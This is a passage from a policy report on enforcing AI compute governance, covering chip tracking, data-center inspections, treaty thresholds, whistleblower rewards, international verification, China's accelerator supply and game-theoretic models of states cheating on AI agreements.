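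These limits are a good reason to track chips instead of searching for buildings. Scher and Thiergart prefer this approach, partly because improvements in distributed training may let many small data centers work as one. Tracking works best for chips that the regulator follows from the factory. Inspectors would still have to search for hidden chips that were made before the rule or by manufacturers it doesn't cover.

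### How small a site would treaties cover?

Some proposed treaties would regulate groups of chips far too small for satellites to find. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues has the lowest limit, and would require any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s fit into two servers. They cost about $500,000 in 2025, so individuals would rarely cross the limit by accident.

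Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because of how long training would take. At half their maximum speed, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² operations, the level at which the treaty would begin to monitor training, and two years to reach 10²⁴, the level it would ban. Someone with fewer chips could therefore break the reporting rule fairly easily but would find it impractical to train a prohibited model.

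Koopmanschap and Barten also compare two proposals that limit a cluster's speed. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, would require a licence for clusters above 10¹⁷ operations per second and prohibit those above 10¹⁹, which is about 100 and 10,000 H100s respectively, counting 16-bit operations. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* sets both limits ten times higher. Only Aguirre's upper limit, at about 100,000 H100s, is well within the range where satellites work reliably.

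A national rule could have the same problem if it used the American cloud rule's threshold, equivalent to about 758 H100s, because most sites near the limit would be too small to identify from space.

Scher and colleagues recognize that their limit would be hard to enforce and propose phasing it in, starting with the largest clusters. Governments would register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The smallest clusters would take up to two years. Satellites would be little help with clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents, so domestic authorities would rely on mandatory reporting, payments to owners who hand over their chips for storage, undercover operations and surveillance of the black market.

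This order makes sense because large clusters are the most dangerous and the easiest to find. But a gradual schedule would give owners of small clusters more time to hide them. Inspectors may therefore not find every small cluster, but the lower limits would still make a hidden one an offence once someone finds it.

### Rewarding people who report violations

A secret data center needs electricians, cooling engineers, hardware suppliers and people to run the chips, and any of them could report it. Relying on informants also works less well at smaller sites, which employ fewer people, but a single informant can expose a building that looks ordinary from outside.

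Scher and colleagues would protect people who report violations in good faith, and their families, from dismissal, prosecution and threats. Confidentiality agreements could not stop anyone from reporting a violation. Governments would also have to offer asylum to whistleblowers from other countries.

The treaty does not require rewards. Scher and colleagues mention payments as an option but worry that governments might see them as paying citizens to betray their countries. A domestic rule would largely avoid this objection, because employees would be reporting a company to their own government. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in successful cases with penalties above $1 million. At those rates, the $37 million fine in the earlier example would produce a reward of $3.7 million to $11.1 million, enough to compensate most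 technicians for the risk to their careers.

If rewards are based on fines, though, an informant who exposed a hidden cluster run by a bankrupt company or a government agency might get nothing. A fixed payment for each undeclared chip would solve this and direct attention to the cases inspectors are least able to find themselves.

### How many inspectors would this take?

Nobody appears to have published a staffing plan for such a regulator. If a pair of inspectors can check 30 chips a day, 300 checks at a site would take them ten days. A pair that spends 100 days a year at data centers, and the rest of its working time travelling and writing reports, could therefore cover roughly ten sites a year.

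Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, though this is probably an undercount. Visiting all of them once a year would take between 67 and 265 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, monitors a similar number of sites. Scher and colleagues put the figure at more than 700 nuclear facilities.

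Inspectors would have much more work if the rule covered smaller sites. The same estimate puts the number of data centers above 0.1 megawatts at 10,000 to 30,000, which would take up to 6,000 inspectors. The actual number of inspectors needed would be lower, since many of these sites have no AI chips and the smallest have fewer than 300 to check. If 6,000 inspectors cost $200,000 each per year, they would add about $60 a year for each of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, which sell for tens of thousands of dollars apiece. The industry could easily afford to cover this through fees.

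Hiring qualified inspectors would be harder than funding them. The regulator would need engineers who understand chip security, and AI companies can pay them more. It could train technicians for routine checks and keep a small group of experts for suspicious cases. It could also use private auditors, as financial regulators do, but auditors have a reason to overlook problems if the operator chooses and pays them. The regulator should assign the auditors itself and repeat some of their checks.

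### Protecting customers' work

Inspectors would not need access to a customer's data to check a chip's features. The operator could move the customer's job to another server before the inspector requested an attestation from the chip. Scher and colleagues would forbid inspectors who supervise training runs from removing data or storage devices, and a domestic regulator could adopt the same rule.

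The register would be sensitive because rivals could see from it how quickly a company was expanding, and an enemy could see which buildings to attack. The regulator could limit the damage from a leak by storing serial numbers separately from addresses and giving each inspector only the records for the next visit.

If the law required workload checks, confidentiality would become much harder. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose using a neutral data center that both the operator and the inspectors have examined and can guard. It would work as follows:

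1. While the operator's chips run, the hardware produces digital fingerprints of the data they use and create. The inspectors receive the fingerprints but not the data.
2. The operator later sends the encrypted data to the neutral data center.
3. A program that both sides have approved confirms that the data matches the fingerprints and tests whether the work followed the rule.
4. Both sides learn the result, and the neutral data center deletes the data.

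Harack and colleagues suggest that a domestic regulator could use this method to prove to companies that it cannot expose their secrets. They know of no existing system that fully achieves this, although they think today's hardware could come close. Security is the main obstacle. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that some governments could probably defeat the confidential-computing features in current chips.

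At military data centers, a location check could reveal a target. A state could exempt them, but other states might suspect it of using the exemption to hide chips. Harack and colleagues suggest putting some military chips in sealed shipping containers, though they call the idea speculative. Inspectors from both sides would examine a container before its owner moved it to a secret place, and it would then keep sending proof that nobody had opened it. If contact stopped for too long, the owner would have to bring it back for inspection.

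### How could one state check another's enforcement?

Weak enforcement in one participating state would affect the others, since developers can rent computing power across borders. A government might also protect its own companies or run a secret project itself. Harack and colleagues distinguish between direct verification, in which foreign or international inspectors visit the data centers, and indirect verification, in which they assess the national regulator. Direct verification gives better information, but governments worried about their secrets will usually prefer indirect verification.

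Indirect checks already exist in aviation and shipping, where international bodies assess how well countries apply common standards. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, has experts from member countries review one another's systems. It publicly lists countries with serious weaknesses, and banks elsewhere become more careful about dealing with them. Participating states could similarly stop accepting cloud licences from a country whose chip regulator failed a review.

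Reviewers could also repeat some of the regulator's inspections. If 1% of its inspection records were false, rechecking 300 at random would have a 95% chance of revealing at least one. But this would not reveal a data center that a government kept off its register, because there would be no inspection record to recheck.

Scher and colleagues propose challenge inspections for suspected secret sites. A state with credible evidence could ask the treaty's Executive Council to order a visit. The host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and officials could watch the site and search departing vehicles in the meantime. Both the host and the requesting state would have to approve the inspectors, and no country would face more than 20 such inspections a year.

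A serious flaw in the procedure is that either the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. They would be the Executive Council's only members at first, and the council could order an inspection only if both agreed. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues used as a model, has a better rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it.

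Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having the United States and China each run their own verification effort, using satellites and other intelligence. The treaty's technical staff would have to share all the information they collected with both countries. If the council agreed that a country had broken the treaty, it could order closer monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. Here too, the United States or China could veto a finding against itself, so the other would have to decide on its own how to respond.

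## Do rules on use close the gaps that rules on manufacture leave?

Even a well-run inspectorate can enforce a rule on use only in states that have adopted it, and only at sites the inspectorate can find. These two limits largely determine how far a rule on use can close the gaps left by a rule on manufacture. In the table, an uncertified maker is one whose accelerators lack approved governance features.

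| Gap | Effect of a deployment-side rule | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Chips from uncertified makers, sold into participating states | Closes it for open sales | Importers cannot clear the chips, and known operators cannot run them |
| The same chips used at home in non-participating states | Leaves it | The rule does not apply to anyone there |
| Altered chips | Narrows it | A chip with its feature switched off stops passing checks, but a forger with a copied key might still pass |
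| Smuggled chips | Narrows it | Declared data centers cannot use them, but hidden ones can |
| Legacy chips | Narrows it, and can eventually close it at declared sites | Operators must register the chips, then retrofit or retire them by a deadline |
| Undeclared sites | Mostly leaves it | Running one becomes an offence, but inspectors still have to find it |
| Remote rental from abroad | Narrows it if the state also regulates buyers | Large purchases leave records, but small or disguised ones are hard to see |

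Several of these gaps leave someone holding an altered, smuggled or unregistered chip, and a rule on use makes a declared data center a bad place to run it. The holder will probably send the chip abroad, run it at an undeclared site or stop using it. Since small sites are hard to find, the rule would be most useful against people who need large clusters.

### How many chips does China make?

China is the largest source of accelerators outside the usual foundries, and Huawei is the largest Chinese maker. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 chips would provide about 880,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, less than 4% of the 23 million that Nvidia will ship. Within Epoch AI's uncertainty range, Huawei's output is at most 6% of Nvidia's. CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, similarly estimates 4% for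 2026, falling to 2% in 2027.

Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million accelerators in 2025. Huawei makes roughly half of China's accelerators, and the other makers' chips are mostly much weaker. Alibaba's chip company, T-Head, has sold an estimated 470,000, but ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts their combined computing power at only 70,500 H100-equivalents.

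Huawei's output is small compared with Nvidia's but large in absolute terms. In theory, 880,000 H100-equivalents could fill eight clusters of 100,000, the size that some frontier developers use. The chips would achieve less than that figure suggests because Huawei's software is less mature. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia.

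High-bandwidth memory is the main limit on Huawei's production. Epoch AI breaks down the 2026 estimate by where the memory comes from:

| Ascend model | Chips in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | A slower type, probably from the Chinese maker CXMT |
| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung memory, and memory smuggled in 2025 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | High-bandwidth memory from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC |
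| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

About a third of these chips depend on foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile of that memory to run out this year. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory plants, that could rise to between 12 and 18 million in 2030. If a rule takes five years to put in place, the supply of uncertified chips might therefore be much larger by then than it is today.

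### Where are the chips used?

Nearly all of Huawei's AI accelerators seem to stay in China. The company put off selling them worldwide because it could not satisfy customers at home, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, September 2026).

Huawei is still interested in foreign markets. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) mentions Malaysia and Egypt as possible markets, and Patrick's *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (2026) adds Latin America. Malaysia's government is considering Huawei chips for a $494 million state AI project, according to Stan's *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (2026).

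Huawei is also selling computing time. TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reports that foreign customers have been able to rent clusters of Ascend 950s since November 30. A company in a participating state could now use these chips without importing any, so an import ban alone would not cover this use.

Chips made in China are only part of the computing power available to Chinese companies. ChinaTalk estimates that this computing power totals 2.8 million H100-equivalents and comes from four sources. The last column assumes that other countries adopt a deployment-side rule and China does not.

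| Source | H100-equivalents | Range | What the rule would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented from data centers abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | Require governance features where the host country takes part |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | Nothing |
| Bought legally from foreign makers | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Nothing |
| Smuggled into China | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | Nothing about chips already there |

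About 64% of this computing power is in China, where other countries' rules on use don't apply. The rest is in foreign data centers, many of them in Southeast Asia, so the effect of such rules depends heavily on whether countries such as Malaysia join. Even then, Chinese customers could keep renting, since the rule would restrict which chips data centers use, not who uses them.

The figures for smuggling and remote rental come from simulations based on scattered reports. ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after one criminal case was reported. A second ChinaTalk analysis, which worked backwards from the needs of Chinese AI models, also produced a total of about 2.8 million. This agreement makes the total more believable, but ChinaTalk claims confidence in its first analysis only to within a factor of ten.

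### Where would the rejected chips go?

Suppose uncertified makers produce 8 units of chips a year. They use or sell 5 in non-participating states and would sell the other 3 to participating states. A perfect ban keeps all 3 out of the participating states. If the makers then sell 2 of them elsewhere, world use of uncertified chips falls only from 8 units to 7.

fall in world use = sales lost to the ban × share that the makers cannot sell elsewhere

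In this example, world use falls by 3 × ⅓, or 1 unit. During a shortage, the makers could sell all 3 units elsewhere, and world use would not fall. Huawei is close to that position now. If chips later became plentiful, the makers might have to cut prices or production, and the ban would have more effect. Lower prices would also let buyers in non-participating states buy more chips.

Even if world use stayed at 8, the ban would let a participating state know that its own declared data centers contained none of these chips. That is useful if the state mainly wants to regulate developers on its own territory, but much less useful if the aim is to stop anyone in the world from training a dangerous model.

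Legacy chips could cause the same problem on a larger scale. If operators in participating states retired 10 million of them and sold a fifth to countries without the rule, those countries would gain 2 million chips, more than Huawei's expected output for 2026. A deadline for retiring legacy chips would therefore need an accompanying export ban.

### Would chipmakers add the features to keep their customers?

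A large enough market can make it worthwhile for a foreign company to meet a standard that its own government does not require. A chipmaker would gain by adding governance features if:

profit kept in participating states > cost of the features + profit lost from buyers who distrust them

A hypothetical company sells 1 million chips a year at a profit of $5,000 each, including 300,000 to participating states. It would lose $1.5 billion a year in profit if it left those markets. If the features cost $300 million a year, the company would do better to add them, unless they drove away more than about a third of its other customers. But if only 50,000 of its chips went to participating states, leaving would lose it $250 million a year, which is less than the features cost, so it would do better to leave.

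Nvidia's history in China shows that a chipmaker will design new products to keep a large market. After the United States restricted exports of Nvidia's best chips in October 2022, the company designed the A800 and H800 to stay within the limits. When the United States tightened the limits a year later, Nvidia designed the H20. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought nearly 1.5 million H20s before the United States stopped those sales too. However, Nvidia made separate chips for China and did not change what it sold elsewhere. A rule requiring governance features might similarly lead chipmakers to make one version for participating states and another for everyone else.

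The opposing argument is that the rule would split the world into two chip markets. Chinese companies would build chips without the features, and countries that disliked monitoring would buy them. When the United States warned companies against using Ascend chips, Fortune (2025) similarly suggested that buyers might have to choose between Nvidia and Huawei. Huawei's prices could make its chips more attractive than they would be on raw speed alone. Epoch AI assumes that an Ascend 950DT costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 does more than three times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips offer equal memory bandwidth per dollar, which often matters more for running a finished model.

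China's AI chip market is already separating from the rest of the world's for reasons other than deployment rules, including China's own restrictions on foreign chips. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports that analysts expect a shift away from Nvidia and AMD. A deployment rule adopted elsewhere could deepen the split by pushing more countries towards Chinese suppliers.

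Epoch AI's figures suggest that Huawei is short of memory rather than customers, so extra foreign demand could not raise its output much in the next two years. That demand could help Huawei more by the end of the decade, when Chinese memory plants may have caught up. More users would also help Huawei find faults in its software, which is one of its main weaknesses. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has argued that export controls spur Chinese chipmaking, but Nvidia has an obvious interest in selling to China.

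The market argument is therefore strong for Nvidia, AMD and any other company that would sell mostly to participating states. It is weak for Huawei, which sells almost all its AI chips in China and answers to a government that objects to American tracking features. The argument would be stronger for Huawei if it had chips to spare and the Chinese government let it export a version with the required features, or if China adopted the rule itself.

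Control over market access may give countries influence for longer than control over technology. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, co-written by a former TSMC lawyer, warns that American export controls will lose force if the United States loses its technological lead. A group of large importers could still set conditions for its own market after that, if enough compliant chips were available.

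### When would a state stay in an agreement?

Market incentives would not be enough if a major power thought it could win an AI race by cheating. Aarne and Petrie use a simple game-theory model to study when two powers would keep an agreement to limit AI development. In the model, FlexHEG devices verify the agreement, and each power either obeys it or secretly breaks it. If one power discovers that the other has cheated, both abandon the limits and race.

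The model gives continued cooperation a value of 1. Losing the race is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe that harms both sides. Winning has some value above 1. Neither power gains by cheating as long as:

value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance that the first cheater wins < 1

Aarne and Petrie's main example sets the value of winning at 1.5 and the chance that a race ends in catastrophe at 10%. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the first cheater's chance of winning is above 74%. Faster detection lowers the cheater's chance of winning, because the other side can respond before it falls far behind. With immediate detection, that chance would be close to 50%.

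| Value of winning | Chance of catastrophe | Cheating pays if the chance of winning is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |

The result depends heavily on the value of winning, which Aarne and Petrie set at 1.5 as a compromise. A state that cared little about gains beyond its current position would put the value near 1, while one that valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size might put it anywhere from 2 to 10. At a 10% chance of catastrophe, any value above about 2.2 makes cheating worthwhile even if the other side detects it immediately, so an ambitious government could break the agreement despite very good verification.

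If the chance of catastrophe is high enough, no state in the model benefits from cheating, even one certain to win. Aarne and Petrie give this threshold as 1 divided by the value of winning, but their own inequality gives 1 minus that fraction. With a value of 1.5, the correct threshold is 33% rather than 67%, so agreements are easier to sustain than the printed formula suggests.

Other assumptions make the model too optimistic. It treats defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe such as nuclear war or the loss of control to AI, though most governments would prefer defeat. If losing were worth 0.3, cheating in the main example would be worthwhile once the chance of winning exceeded 68%, instead of 74%. The model also leaves out minor violations, but real governments would have to decide how to respond to a refused inspection or a few missing chips.

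The country in the lead has less reason to join an agreement. If it had an 80% chance of winning and valued victory at 1.5, it would gain by joining only if it put the chance of catastrophe above about 17%. Aarne and Petrie suggest the country behind could offer concessions to make joining more attractive.

Hidden chips matter here because they raise a cheater's chance of winning. A government with 200,000 unregistered accelerators could build a lead before anyone noticed, while one with only registered chips would have to start its violation in view of inspectors. A rule on use could make an agreement more stable by bringing legacy and imported chips onto the register. But the model has only two players, so it cannot show how the two would respond if a third country refused to join and kept building.

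The kind of governance feature also matters. If the features only report violations, both sides still have large amounts of unrestricted computing power, and if the rules collapsed, a very fast race could start. If the features block violations, cheating is harder, but a state that got around the block would have a bigger advantage over rivals whose chips were still restricted.

### Are new chips easier to track than old ones?

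Peter Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *The Closing Window* that tracking new production is much easier than tracking chips that companies have already sold. If so, rules on manufacture handle the easier task and leave the harder one, tracking chips already sold, to rules on use.

Epoch AI found that four designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and most of its advanced packaging capacity in 2025, measured by value. They used only about 12% of advanced logic production, because the same factories also make processors for phones and other products. A regulator would therefore find it easier to count accelerators at packaging plants than to search for them among everything a foundry makes.

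Koopmanschap and Barten expect chip tracking from the factory to keep working even if regulators have to worry about much smaller clusters, and if tracking failed, governments could halt production at a handful of plants. Existing chips are harder to track because researchers know who owns most of them but not where they are. If every new chip entered a monitored facility, inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

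The best evidence against the claim comes from TSMC, the most important factory in the chain. CSIS describes how Chinese companies used front companies and intermediary designers to obtain TSMC-made chips that ended up with Huawei. Advisor Perspectives (2025) puts the total at 2.9 million Ascend 910B dies (a die is the piece of silicon that does the computing). Each 910C chip contains two of these dies, so the total was enough for up to 1.45 million chips. At ChinaTalk's conversion rate, those chips would provide about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, more than twice ChinaTalk's estimate for all the finished chips smuggled into China.

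One failure at a factory can release more computing power than years of smuggling. The loss is easier to measure, though, because the factory has records and the dies came from one supplier. For smuggled chips, ChinaTalk's upper estimate is seven times its lower one. A regulator can also correct a failure at one foundry more easily than it can find thousands of boxes of smuggled chips in warehouses.

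However, a new chip is easy to track only for a short time. CSIS points out that exporters generally cannot see whether their customers pass chips on, and that the US system it examined relied heavily on buyers' own reports. Without regular location checks, a new chip could within a year be as hard to find as one sold years ago.

Barnett's claim also depends on which countries take part. China's accelerator industry is concentrated too, with SMIC making most of the logic chips and CXMT making most of the domestic high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors could count China's chips at a few plants if it joined, but that concentration would be of little use to anyone outside China if it did not.

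The claim is right for chips made in participating states, as long as someone checks who is really ordering them. It supports using both kinds of rule and starting the rules on manufacture early. ChinaTalk cites 20 million H100-equivalents for all the leading designers' chips to date, and Nvidia alone will ship 23 million in 2026. Each year of delay can therefore add more computing power to the hard-to-track group than all previous years combined.

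### What happens to a size threshold as AI becomes more efficient?

A rule that covers only large clusters becomes weaker every year as AI becomes more efficient. Suppose training a certain dangerous model takes 100,000 H100-equivalents today. The table shows how long it would take before smaller clusters could train it, at the slowest and fastest rates of progress that *The Closing Window* cites.

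| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | If needs fall 3-fold a year | If needs fall 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (satellites can usually find it) | 2.1 years | 7 months |
| 758 (the limit in the US cloud rule) | 4.4 years | 1.2 years |
| 16 (the lowest limit in a proposed treaty) | 8 years | 2.1 years |

Even at the slowest rate, satellites would no longer reliably detect such a project in about two years. Faster chips also make the clusters physically smaller. By Epoch AI's estimates, an average Nvidia chip shipped in 2026 equals about 3.9 H100s. A cluster of 758 H100-equivalents would need about 195 of these chips, which fit into 25 eight-chip servers.

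Aarne and Petrie propose that governments keep renegotiating their thresholds, tightening them if small clusters prove more dangerous than expected and loosening them if defences improve. This works only if countries agree to the changes, because a country with its own chip industry could ignore a new, lower limit. Lower limits would also cover many more owners, so a regulator that once dealt with a few hundred large operators might have to deal with thousands of universities, hospitals and small companies.

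*The Closing Window* points out that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on a few. If someone had already trained and leaked a dangerous model, a limit of 758 H100-equivalents would do almost nothing to stop people from running it.

A deployment-side rule can avoid part of this problem by applying to every data-center chip, regardless of cluster size. The regulator would not have to lower a limit every year, and an operator could not evade the rule by splitting up a cluster. But small owners would have to register and maintain chips that are harmless on their own, and theft would matter more because a few stolen chips could do more. *The Closing Window* suggests limiting direct sales to small buyers and encouraging them to rent from large cloud companies instead. Most small users would then have no chips of their own to hide, and inspectors would have fewer buildings to visit.
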